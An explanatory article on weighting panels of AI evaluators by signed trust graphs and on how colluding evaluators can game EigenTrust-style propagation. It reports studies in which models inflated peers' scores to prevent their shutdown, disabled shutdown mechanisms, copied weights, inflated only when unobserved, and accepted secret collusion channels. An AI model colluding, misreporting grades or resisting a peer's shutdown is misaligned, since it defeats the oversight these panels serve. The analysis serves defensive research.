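# Weighting AI evaluators by trust and distrust on a signed graph, and how far this resists collusion

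## The problem of weighting many AI evaluators

Trust propagation is a family of methods for deciding how much weight to give each member of a group, starting from the members' opinions of one another. Computer scientists developed these methods for web pages, file-sharing networks and consumer review sites. They could also help weight AI evaluators, since AI systems increasingly grade, audit and monitor other AI systems, and whoever runs a panel of them has to combine many verdicts into one. If the members can express distrust as well as trust, their opinions form a signed graph, in which each node is a member and each edge between two members is positive or negative and may also have a numerical strength.

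Suppose a developer asks 100 AI evaluators whether a new model is safe to release. An evaluator here is an AI system that grades, audits or monitors something, and its report is the verdict it gives. The model is unsafe, but twenty of the evaluators have coordinated to report "safe". Each report is based on thousands of test runs, far more than the developer's staff can check, but the staff can decide how much weight to give each report.

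### What an equal vote throws away

The simplest rule counts every report once. If all 80 honest evaluators get the answer right, "unsafe" wins by 80 to 20. But honest evaluators make mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models judged how pairs of sentences relate logically, and their individual error rates on the main dataset ran from 28% to 36%. At a 35% error rate, about 28 of the 80 honest evaluators would mistakenly vote "safe" along with the 20 colluders, for a total of about 48 votes. Even if those mistakes were independent of one another, "safe" would win an outright majority a little more than one time in four.

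Meanwhile the panel holds information that the count ignores. Evaluators that have worked on the same items have seen one another's reports, and one may have rerun another's tests and failed to get the same result. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, worked out what such knowledge is worth when it comes as a plain accuracy figure. For an evaluator that is right with probability x on questions with K possible answers, the best weight is

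ln( (K − 1) · x / (1 − x) ).

On a yes-or-no question, this gives a weight of 2.20 to an evaluator that is right 90% of the time, 0.41 to one that is right 60% of the time, and 0 to one that guesses at random. Ai and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers does better if the evaluators' errors are independent given the right answer. Equal weights are optimal when all the evaluators are equally accurate.

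x is hard to find because measuring accuracy takes many questions with known answers. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses models trained beforehand to predict how reliable each judge will be on a particular text, then weights the best few judges in proportion to those predictions. Ai and colleagues also estimate accuracy from patterns of agreement alone, but they assume that no evaluator does worse than random guessing, which is false when twenty evaluators lie together on the one item that matters.

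Weights can also come from the evaluators' opinions of one another, as in early work with language models. *PRD* (2023) has models review each other's answers and recomputes the weighted scores until they stop changing. *PiCO* (2024) learns a weight for each model on the assumption that stronger models are also more persuasive judges. Both methods look circular, because whether to believe A's opinion of B depends on how reliable A is, and the evidence about A comes from other evaluators, including B.

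### How the circle closes

Web search faced the same circularity in the 1990s. Aaronson's *Eigenmorality* explains how Google's PageRank resolved it. PageRank treats a page as important if important pages link to it. To calculate importance, it gives every page the same starting credit, has each page pass its credit along its links, and repeats this until the amounts settle. It then ranks the pages by those amounts.

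An endorsement is a positive edge, meaning that one evaluator judges another reliable. A denunciation is a negative edge, meaning that one evaluator judges another unreliable or dishonest. *A Survey of Signed Network Mining in Social Media* (Tang, Chang and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual representation of such a graph, a square table, or matrix, with +1 in row i and column j if i endorses j, −1 if i denounces j, and 0 if there is no edge. An algorithm combines all the edges to give each evaluator a number, called its trust score.

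Take three evaluators and, for now, endorsements only. A endorses B and C, B endorses A, and C endorses A and B. Each evaluator has one unit of endorsement to give and splits it equally:

| | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| from B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| from C | ½ | ½ | 0 |

A, B and C each start with a trust score of 1/3. After one round A holds 1/2, B holds 1/3 and C holds 1/6. After two rounds the scores are 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25, and with more rounds they approach 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. Another round would leave those final scores unchanged. For example, A would receive all of B's 3/9 and half of C's 2/9, which again makes 4/9. If T is the table and t is the list of final scores, then t_j = Σ_i t_i T_ij. This makes t an eigenvector of T, which means that multiplying it by T only scales it, here by a factor of 1.

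The scores can also be understood as a random walk. A walker starts at one evaluator, moves to a random one of the evaluators that it endorses, and repeats this forever. The walker spends 4/9 of the time at A and 2/9 at C. Adding up the columns would give C only 1/6 of the total. C scores higher under the random walk because its only endorser is A, the evaluator with the highest score.

Now let C denounce B instead of endorsing it, so that the last row reads ½, −½, 0. A step can't have probability −½, and Tang and colleagues note that PageRank requires all links to be positive. If we do the arithmetic anyway, the scores never settle. After several rounds they swing between roughly 0.15, −0.11 and −0.07 for A, B and C and the same numbers with their signs reversed, so A is the most trusted evaluator in one round and the least trusted in the next. Scores on other signed graphs do settle, but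 here one denunciation among three evaluators is enough to prevent it.

Designers of reputation systems met this problem early. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) applied the web-ranking idea to file sharing, where users needed to avoid peers that served fake files. Peers could rate a download as bad, but the algorithm replaced every negative total with zero. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a peer with a bad record look the same as a stranger. *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (Guha, Kumar and colleagues, 2004) kept the negative edges, using data from the review site Epinions. Guha and colleagues warned that the leading eigenvector of a signed matrix may not consist of real numbers.

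### The example panel and two measures of resistance

The example panel is the 100 evaluators of the release decision. Eighty honest evaluators report what they find and endorse or denounce others based on what they have seen, though they make some mistakes in both. The other twenty form a colluding group that coordinates its reports and edges to promote a false verdict. Kamvar and colleagues describe the same behaviour among file-sharers who rate each other highly and everybody else poorly.

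The 20 colluders can give one another 380 endorsements, since each can endorse the other 19. They can do this freely, but they have less control over the 1,600 possible edges from honest evaluators to colluders. An endorsement on one of these edges is misplaced. If honest evaluators form an opinion of every colluder and wrongly endorse in 5% of cases, there are 80 misplaced endorsements, an average of one per honest evaluator.

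One measure of a weighting rule's resistance to collusion is the colluders' share of the total weight divided by their share of the evaluators. If 20% of the evaluators collude, an equal vote gives them 20% of the weight, a ratio of 1. A rule that brings the ratio below 1 has made use of the evaluators' information. If the ratio is above 1, the colluders have gained by gaming the rule, and the developer would have done better to use an equal vote.

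The other measure is the smallest group that can flip the verdict. It depends on how often honest evaluators err. If colluders hold a share s of the weight and a fraction e of the honest weight is on the wrong side, "safe" wins when s + (1 − s)e exceeds one half. In a panel of 100 this works out as follows:

| Honest reports that are wrong | Share of weight colluders must exceed | Smallest flipping group under equal votes |
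|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 51 |
| 20% | 37.5% | 38 |
| 35% | 23.1% | 24 |

A rule can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Under some rules, a group of 20 colluders might lose nearly all its weight while a group of 45 would control the whole decision, because past some size the colluders' endorsements outweigh everyone else's. A stricter voting rule does not remove the problem. If a single "unsafe" report could block a release, the 20 colluders could not force the release of a model, but any one saboteur could block every model.

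### Collusion, false identities and honest error

The colluders in the example panel are separate systems that the developer admitted, and some may have good records. A different threat is that one party invents members. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that where no central authority vouches for identities, a single party can in practice always pose as many. Guha and colleagues distrust plain opinion counts on the web for this reason, since a coalition can easily "adopt many personas". A panel with a fixed roster can address this threat by registering its members. Without registration, the size of the smallest flipping group means little, because the attacker can add members freely. The two threats are harder to tell apart when one supplier enters twenty lightly modified copies of the same model, each properly registered. The copies count as twenty members even though a single instruction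 from the supplier could move them all.

Honest error can be hard to tell from collusion, because judges can make the same mistakes without coordinating. In Kohli's test, nine judges from seven model families were not told to coordinate, yet all nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. Independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Kohli calculates the number of effectively independent votes as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.391, nine judges count as 2.18 independent votes. At the same φ, the example panel's 80 honest evaluators count as about 2.5.

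Correlated errors affect the verdict more than the colluders do. If honest evaluators err independently at a rate of 35%, the number of mistaken honest votes has a standard deviation of about 4. With Kohli's correlation, the standard deviation rises to about 24, which is larger than the entire colluding group. This correlation may not carry over to auditing a model, which is a different kind of task, and the "right" answers were the majority choices of 100 human annotators on sentences that people often read differently. But the difficulty of the items explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall against independent voters on the main dataset, and a separate test on choosing the better of two responses gave a similar number of effective votes, 2.0.

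Trust scores do little to correct shared blind spots. Kohli tried established methods of reweighting judges, even with the right answers supplied, and they closed at most 11% of the gap. Trust scores also risk marking honest evaluators as colluders. Evaluators with a common blind spot make the same mistakes, and if they endorse those they agree with, their part of the graph looks much like a colluding group's. The difference is that a blind spot causes errors whenever a certain kind of item appears, while a colluder can be accurate for a thousand items and then lie on the next.

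### Signed trust among AI systems so far

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published system to the one described here. It has language models judge one another and weights each judge by its own score, but its trust values are never negative. At least two systems built for other purposes use signed edges between AI agents.

*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) ranks software agents that offer services, and can turn moderation flags for spam or malicious behaviour into negative edges. In a trial with 50 agents, flagging two malicious ones cut their reputation by 60% to 66%. The proof that scores settle requires α(1 + β) to be less than 1, where α is the share of reputation passed along at each step and β is the strength of distrust relative to trust. At the usual α of 0.85, the proof therefore holds only if β is below about 0.18, which means a denunciation counts for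 less than a fifth as much as an endorsement. In tests, attacks by small rings of agents changed the accuracy of search results by at most 4 percentage points, but this doesn't measure how much weight a ring obtains.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation*, look for malicious agents in a team of language models that discuss a question over several rounds. A separate language model labels each message +1 if the receiver built on it, 0 if the receiver ignored it and −1 if the receiver contradicted it. Agents whose last answer matches the team's final answer start with a score of +1, and the rest start with −1. The algorithm then works backwards through the rounds, giving each agent the average of its receivers' scores, each multiplied by the label on the message that receiver got. Messages only run forward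 in time, so the graph has no loops and one pass is enough. The system then cuts off any agent whose score differs from the others' by 1.5 or more on average.

When five GPT-4o agents answered multiple-choice questions, an attack lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 76.3%, and the defence raised it to 85.4%. The defence identified the attackers in more than 90% of cases, but in just over 80% when they knew how the scoring worked.

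These are good results for small teams, but the cut-off can fail against large groups. Scores lie between −1 and 1, so a colluder can differ from an honest agent by at most 2, and colluders who act alike do not differ from each other at all. In a panel of 100, each member of a group of 20 could show an average difference of up to 1.62 and so get caught. In a group of 26, the maximum is 1.49, and the rule would never flag anyone. Wu and colleagues chose the cut-off by experiment and leave attacks by very large groups to future work. Their system also gets every sign from an outside model, whereas in the release decision the evaluators supply their own, and 20 of them have a reason to lie.

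## Where positive and negative edges come from

To run any algorithm that spreads trust through the example panel, the developer first needs a table of up to 9,900 signed numbers, one for each evaluator's view of each other evaluator. These numbers can come from four sources, and a plus sign means something different for each. Evaluators can rate one another, or they can read and review one another's reasoning. The developer can also compare two evaluators' reports on the same items, or run spot checks with items whose right answers come from an independent source.

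| Source of the edge | Plus | Minus | No edge | What a colluder controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | The rater calls the other reliable | The rater calls the other unreliable or dishonest | The rater has no opinion, or declined to give one | Every rating it gives |
| Agreement on shared items | The two agree more often than chance | The two agree less often than chance | The two have no items in common | Its own reports, which are one side of every comparison |
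| Spot checks | The evaluator does better than guessing | The evaluator does worse than guessing | Nobody has tested the evaluator | Its effort on any item it recognises as a check |
| Review of reasoning | The reviewer finds the reasoning sound | The reviewer finds an error or a fabrication | Nobody has read the reasoning | The reasoning it writes, and its reviews of others |

### Collecting the edges

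A direct rating can reflect knowledge that a statistic would miss, such as a single failed attempt to reproduce another evaluator's tests. But a colluder can enter any ratings it likes in its own row, including negative ones for evaluators who threaten the group, and it may influence the ratings that honest evaluators enter in theirs. Shu (2026), in *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, found that a quoted judgment from a fellow panel member pulls judges towards it even when it is forged. This is a good reason to collect ratings before evaluators see one another's.

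The developer can infer agreement edges from evaluators' verdicts, without asking evaluators to declare anything. The developer counts how often two evaluators gave the same verdict and adds a positive edge if they agreed more often than expected by chance. Chance agreement can be very high. If two evaluators ignore the evidence and each report "safe" at random 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of items. Their reports are uncorrelated, so correlation is a better basis for an edge than the raw agreement rate.

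Agreement is also symmetric, which helps colluders. When a colluder agrees with an honest evaluator, the honest evaluator's row gets a positive entry for the colluder, regardless of how the honest evaluator would rate it. A colluder that lies on one item in a thousand lowers its rate of agreement with anyone by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

Spot checks set an edge according to how accurately an evaluator answers. The edge normally runs from the developer, added to the graph as an extra node, to the evaluator being tested. On yes-or-no items, an evaluator with accuracy x could receive an edge of 2x − 1, which is +0.8 at 90% accuracy, 0 for guessing and −0.4 at 30%. A colluder has to answer the checks correctly to get a positive edge, but it can answer correctly on the items it recognises as checks and lie on the others.

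Reviewing an evaluator's reasoning can reveal that it reached the right verdict by luck, which comparing verdicts can't do. But this requires a critical reviewer, and AI reviewers tend to be lenient. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI judges that decide whether a software agent has completed a task on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. The judges relied far more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss failed runs that ended with a claim of success. A colluding evaluator also writes the account of its own reasoning, so it could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

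When reviewers are lenient, a plus is weaker evidence than a minus. Suppose half of the reasoning under review is sound, and an honest reviewer wrongly approves 30% of the unsound half and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound half. Then 75% of its pluses are deserved, and 87.5% of its minuses are. A developer who has recorded such errors could give minuses more strength than pluses, though this would also strengthen colluders' minuses.

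### What zero means

Many algorithms only accept numbers of zero or more. Adding a constant to every entry in the table removes the negative numbers and keeps the order, but it also treats strangers as partly endorsed. For example, adding 1 to entries of −1, 0 and +1 gives 0, 1 and 2, so a stranger gets half the score of an endorsed evaluator.

Suppose an evaluator in the example panel has endorsed 16 others, denounced 4 and formed no opinion of the remaining 79. Before the shift, the 16 endorsed evaluators would share all of the trust it passes on, at 6.25% each. After the shift, its row adds up to 111, of which the 79 strangers hold 79. They receive 71% of the trust and the endorsed evaluators receive 29%, or 1.8% each. The result is close to an equal vote. A colluder that no honest evaluator has examined receives half as much trust from each honest evaluator as an evaluator that earned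 its endorsement.

The developer could instead shift only the edges that exist and leave strangers at zero. Adding 1 turns every denunciation into a zero, which loses the same information as EigenTrust does. Adding 2 turns denunciations into 1 and endorsements into 3, so an evaluator with four denunciations and no endorsements scores 4 and outranks one with a single endorsement, which scores 3. Whatever the constant, the shift loses the distinction the signs were meant to record between evidence for an evaluator, evidence against it and no evidence.

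Even without a shift, zero can mean either that two evaluators agree exactly as often as chance would predict or that they have never worked on the same item. There is evidence about the pair only in the first case. A second table that records the number of observations behind each edge distinguishes the two cases. It also distinguishes an evaluator that passed 9 of 10 spot checks from one that passed 900 of 1,000, since both get +0.8.

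### Why each evaluator's total is capped

If evaluators could choose the strength of their edges freely, a colluder could endorse its 19 partners at strength 1,000 while honest evaluators used strength 1. The usual remedy is to divide each edge by the total strength of everything the evaluator sends out:

T_ij = r_ij / Σ_k |r_ik|

Here r_ij is the raw edge from i to j, and the total uses absolute values so that negative edges count towards it just as positive ones do. Each evaluator then has one unit to distribute. The 20 colluders have 20 units in total, however highly they rate one another, and the 80 honest evaluators have 80.

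Without the absolute-value bars, an evaluator with six endorsements and five denunciations would have a total of 1, so each of its edges would keep its full strength and it would send out 11 units. With five of each, the developer would be dividing by zero. The bars also stop the scores from growing without limit. If no row exceeds one unit in absolute size, the sum of the trust scores' absolute values can't grow from one round to the next, although individual scores may still swing between positive and negative.

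Dividing an evaluator's weights so that they total one unit removes information about how strong its judgments were overall. An evaluator with one lukewarm endorsement sends its whole unit to a single recipient, while one that has carefully examined 20 others gives each of them a twentieth. Denunciations also count toward the unit, so an honest evaluator that denounces all 20 colluders has less weight left for endorsing reliable colleagues. The developer can reduce the first problem by letting evaluators send out less than a full unit, but then has to decide where the rest goes.

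### Trust in work and trust in opinions

If A endorses B and B endorses C, propagation gives C some of A's trust, even if A has never dealt with C. This makes sense only if B is a good judge of other evaluators, but A may have endorsed B only for its skill at auditing models. Agreement edges, spot checks and reviews of reasoning usually measure auditing skill. Direct ratings often do too, unless the developer asks separately about B's opinions of other evaluators.

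Propagation assumes that an evaluator that does good work also judges other evaluators well. This is reasonable for honest evaluators, since one that is careful with evidence about a model is probably careful with evidence about another evaluator. EigenBench, for example, relies on this assumption when it weights each judge by that judge's own score. The assumption fails for a capable deceiver, which can do excellent work for as long as that work gives it influence.

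Suppose one of the 20 colluders, D, audits accurately for a year and earns endorsements from 40 of the 80 honest evaluators. If everyone starts with one unit of trust and each of those 40 splits its unit equally among 16 endorsements, D receives 40/16 = 2.5 units from them in the first round. D endorses only its 19 partners, so those 2.5 units go to them in the second round, even though no honest evaluator endorsed them. All 40 endorsements were correct about D's work, but the group needs only one accurate auditor to gain this trust, and the other 19 don't have to do the work.

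One way to block this is to keep two tables, W for trust in work and O for trust in opinions. The developer propagates along O to find how much say each evaluator should have about the others, and uses W only at the last step:

weight of C's report = Σ_B o_B · W_BC

where o_B is B's score from propagation along O. D's reports would still carry the weight that its accuracy deserves, but its endorsements would count for little until it had shown that it could judge other evaluators. To test this, the developer could add some evaluators of known quality to the panel and see who endorses the bad ones. That costs more than checking reports, and a colluder could pass by denouncing planted evaluators while protecting its partners.

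### Agreement among judges that share errors

Even without collusion, the developer needs to know how reliable a positive edge between honest evaluators is. For agreement edges, the most detailed evidence comes from Kohli's study of nine language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each model judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets, and the correct answer was again the one chosen by the majority of 100 human annotators. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two hypotheses.

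To find out what independent judges would have achieved, Kohli measured each model's typical mistakes on easy, medium and hard items, and then simulated 10,000 votes per item in which the models made those mistakes independently of one another. The real panel fell well short on every dataset:

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of independent votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
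| Accuracy if the nine were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Actual accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Shortfall, in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

On two of the three datasets, the developer would have done better to use only the best of the nine judges, given a way to identify it. Human annotators agree with one another less closely than these judges do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same items, though this treats the annotators as interchangeable.

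Unanimity was a poor guide to correctness. All nine models agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, so all 36 pairs of models would have received a plus on each of them, but the shared answer was wrong on 9.1% of those items.

Of the reweighting methods Kohli tried, Dawid-Skene is the closest to weighting by agreement edges. It estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone. It lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. The AlphaNLI gain, which is the 11% mentioned earlier, was the best result from any method that behaved consistently. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy, which requires knowing the right answers, added at most 0.2 percentage points on these datasets. A third method gave less weight to judges whose errors were strongly correlated. It closed 21% of the gap on a separate test of preferences between two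 responses, but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

A small example shows how agreement can reward shared error. Five evaluators judge 100 yes-or-no items. A, B and C have the same blind spot and are wrong on the same 30 items. D and E are each wrong on only 10 items, and their mistakes are independent of each other's and of the blind spot. A, B and C agree with one another every time. D agrees with A on 66 items, because both are right on 63 and both are wrong on 3. D and E agree on 82. If the edge between two evaluators is their agreements minus their disagreements, divided by 100, the edges are as follows:

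| | A | B | C | D | E | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 2.64 | 70% |
| B | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 2.64 | 70% |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.32 | 0.32 | 2.64 | 70% |
| D | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | – | 0.64 | 1.60 | 90% |
| E | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | – | 1.60 | 90% |

Each evaluator then splits one unit of trust in proportion to its row, and the process repeats until the scores settle. Because the table is symmetric, the final scores are proportional to the row totals. A, B and C end up with 71% of the trust, compared with 60% in an equal vote, and the two most accurate evaluators share the other 29%.

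A, B and C always give the same report, so they count as one evaluator with 70% accuracy. The optimal weights for independent evaluators would be 0.85 for the three together and 2.20 each for D and E, which gives the trio 16% of the total weight. With these weights, the verdicts would be right about 94% of the time. If the trio instead had 71% of the trust, or three votes out of five, it would decide every item and the panel would be right 70% of the time.

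Using models from different companies, or discounting agreement between models from the same one, would have done little to avoid this in Kohli's panel. The average correlation between errors was 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. That is a bad sign for reviews of reasoning, since a reviewer is unlikely to catch a mistake it would make itself.

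### Ratings that decide another system's fate

An evaluator that rates another directly can use everything it knows, which is a possible advantage over inferring edges from agreement. But if the developer removes evaluators that receive many negative ratings, every rating has consequences for another AI system, and several experiments suggest that such consequences change what the rater reports.

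Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on office tasks at an invented company. In some tasks the model had to assess a second AI agent, its peer, and nobody asked it to protect that peer. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, describes the set-up in detail. In one scenario, the model scores 20 of the peer's answers, and company policy is to shut down any agent that averages below a threshold of 80% or 90%. The answers are bad enough that an accurate score means shutdown. In another scenario, the model grades the peer's financial results, and the accurate grade again triggers shutdown.

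The team also varied the history between the model and its peer. The model reads a record of 47 rounds of trust games with the peer. The games went very well, moderately well or badly, with trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 and 2.1 out of 10 respectively. An honest grader should ignore this record because the games have nothing to do with the quality of the answers.

To separate protection from ordinary generosity, the team measures how often each model lifts the peer's score above the threshold when the documents include a shutdown policy, then subtracts how often it does so when they mention no shutdown. If a model inflated the score in 30 of 100 runs with the policy and in 10 of 100 without it, the result would be 20 percentage points.

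All eight models protected peers in some way, even peers with a record of not cooperating, though they protected cooperative ones more often. Potter and colleagues report rates of up to 99%, but this is the highest figure across several kinds of behaviour, not a rate of score inflation. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) attributes the most extreme figures to more drastic acts: Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a friendly peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. Score inflation bears directly on endorsements. Gemini 3 Pro's private notes, for instance, show it inventing technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. In some cases, models inflated scores only when they did not think people were watching.

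Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused openly when a task would get the peer shut down, calling the task unethical. On a panel, a refusal like that would leave an edge out of the graph, and the developer might assume the evaluator had no information, even though it had seen poor work.

An independent replication with five of the models found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios, but its samples were too small to confirm the size of the effect. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee, with dismissal instead of shutdown as the penalty for a low score. Across the four models tested this way, protection of AI peers and humans did not differ significantly.

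That result counts against the idea that AI systems side with their own kind. But a general reluctance to harm colleagues can still distort a signed graph, even if AI systems have no special loyalty to each other. If every evaluator rates everyone two points too high on a ten-point scale, the ratings stay in the same order but many denunciations become endorsements. Subtracting two points from every rating would fix this only if the leniency were uniform, and Potter and colleagues found that it depends on the history between rater and peer. Evaluators that have worked well together would then endorse one another too readily, as colluders do.

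The effect varies by model. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 on shutdown decisions and found three patterns: some models overrode the instruction, some refused on ethical grounds and some complied fully. The follow-up's default set-up also uses the same model as both peer and rater, so the rates may not carry over to a panel of different models.

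Evaluators can also become more lenient when told what their verdict will lead to, even if they share no history with the model they are judging. *Context Over Content* (2026) had three models judge whether responses were harmful, and in some runs mentioned a consequence of the verdict, such as retraining, decommissioning or deployment of the model that wrote them. The judges became more lenient in 58 of 72 comparisons. In the largest drop, DeepSeek-R1 labelled 23.3% of a set of responses unsafe, down from 33.1%. The prospect of deployment also made judges more lenient, though the experimenters had expected it to make them stricter. For the example panel, this suggests collecting ratings without mentioning what depends on them. The developer could also have evaluators rate the same work with and without a stated consequence, as in the peer experiments, and give less weight to those whose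 ratings shift.

### Self-preference and secret alliances

The developer can forbid evaluators to endorse themselves, but this does little if the panel contains several copies of one model, which can still endorse each other. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes experiments in which language models recognised and favoured their own outputs, and stronger recognition led to more bias.

*Breaking the Mirror* also notes that fine-tuning a model to recognise its own answers better increased its favouritism towards them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Early measurements did not separate this from bias, so part of the early evidence was weaker than it looked.

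*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference bias even when judges graded against a list of specific criteria, and the bias was stronger for outputs that a judge recognised as its own. Twenty lightly modified copies of one model may therefore endorse one another's work without any instruction from their supplier.

Models must be willing to join in deliberate collusion, and many have shown this willingness in games. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models a secret advantage shared with one other player, either a private channel or strategic hints. They told the models that this was unfair to the other players, and the models could decline without penalty. Ten of the twelve accepted at least 98% of the time.

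Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every such offer. When the offers were described neutrally, with no mention of unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. A model's refusal in one test is therefore weak evidence that it can be trusted in another. To form an alliance, the chosen partner also had to agree. GPT-4.1 accepted every channel offer, but only 30% of its attempts produced an active alliance, largely because it often chose Claude, which declined.

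These were competitive games, in which players try to gain an advantage over each other. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied cooperative tasks, where all agents are meant to share a goal. They gave two agents a private channel with no instruction to collude, and across nineteen models they observed what they call unprompted collusion, both in conversations and in actions. In the sample message they print, one agent privately claims a task and suggests that the other take a different one, which is milder than agreeing to pass an unsafe model.

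Nakamura and colleagues also found agents that made plans in their messages to collude but often did not act on them. A developer who reads the panel's private messages could therefore denounce evaluators whose reports were honest. A developer who looks only at the reports could miss a plan that the group has not yet carried out.

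## Propagating endorsements alone

The simplest way to propagate trust is to ignore denunciations and use only endorsements. EigenTrust, the file-sharing algorithm by Kamvar and colleagues, works this way, and Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) note that researchers still often use it as a benchmark. Using only endorsements also lets us calculate exactly what a colluding group gains when its members endorse one another.

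### EigenTrust step by step

Each peer starts with local ratings. It counts its satisfactory downloads from every other peer and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. An evaluator in the example panel could do the same with its attempts to reproduce other evaluators' tests. Suppose A reproduced 8 of B's results and failed on 2, reproduced 3 of C's and failed on 1, reproduced 1 of D's and failed on 4, and never checked E. EigenTrust sets negative totals to zero and divides the row by its sum:

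| A's view of | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes minus failures | 6 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Negative totals set to zero | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Divided by the row's sum | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The evaluators' rows together form the table T. As in the earlier example with three evaluators, the algorithm repeatedly multiplies the list of scores t by T until the scores stop changing (t = tT). Each final score is the share of time a random walker spends at that evaluator. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

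These steps give D the same score as the unchecked E, and they also hide how often a peer fails. Fan, Liu and colleagues point out in *EigenTrust++* that a peer with 20 good transactions and no bad ones gets the same local rating as a peer with 10,000 good and 9,980 bad.

The resulting scores are also only relative. *Flow-based reputation* (Simone, Škorić and Zannone, 2012) gives an example in which a user rates 1,000 transactions with each of three sellers. In the first market, Bob gets 1 positive rating, Charlie gets 9 positive ratings and David gets 900 negative ratings, with all other ratings neutral. In the second, Bob gets 100 positive ratings, Charlie gets 900, and David gets 200 positive and 200 negative. EigenTrust gives Bob 0.1, Charlie 0.9 and David 0 in both markets. The developer can therefore use the scores to divide weight among a panel's members, but not to judge whether any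 member is good enough to rely on.

### The restart

Without a further step, the scores may never settle. If A and B endorse only each other, a walker that starts at A alternates between them forever. A group that endorses only its own members causes a worse problem, because a walker that enters it never leaves.

PageRank solves both problems with a restart. At each step there is a fixed probability that the walker ignores the links and jumps to a page chosen at random. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, give 15% as a typical value, which means a jump about every seven steps. If a is the restart probability and p lists each evaluator's share of the restarts, the final scores satisfy

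t = (1 − a) tT + a p

In PageRank, p usually gives every page the same share. In EigenTrust, p is zero except for a few trusted seeds, such as the designers of the network. Peers that have rated no one positively also pass their trust to the seeds. Kamvar and colleagues warn that a seed which belongs to a colluding group would compromise the algorithm, so they suggest choosing very few. Relying on seeds can also hurt honest evaluators, because an evaluator gets a score of zero if no chain of endorsements connects a seed to it, however good its work is.

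### What mutual endorsement gains

To see what the colluders in the example panel gain, it is enough to follow their combined share of the trust, c. Suppose honest evaluators give 5% of their endorsement to colluders, which is one misplaced endorsement in every twenty of equal strength. Colluders give all of theirs to one another. Without a restart, the colluders keep what they have in each round and gain 5% of what the honest evaluators hold:

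new c = c + 0.05(1 − c)

Honest evaluators start with 80% of the trust and lose a twentieth of their share each round. They hold 48% after ten rounds and 6% after fifty, and the colluders eventually hold all of it. A lower rate of misplaced endorsement would only delay this.

Now add a 15% restart spread evenly over the panel, so that 20% of restarts land on colluders. Once the scores settle,

c = 0.85 [c + 0.05(1 − c)] + 0.15 × 0.20

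c = 0.8075c + 0.0725

c = 0.0725 / 0.1925 ≈ 38%

If restarts go only to honest trusted seeds, the 0.15 × 0.20 term disappears and c = 0.0425 / 0.1925, or about 22%. With the even restart, if the colluders endorsed others as honest evaluators do, giving 5% to their own group and 95% to the rest, their share would be 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.20, or about 7%.

Mutual endorsement therefore multiplies the colluders' share by 1/0.1925, or 5.2. If m is the share of honest endorsement that goes to colluders, the multiplier is

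1 / (a + (1 − a)m)

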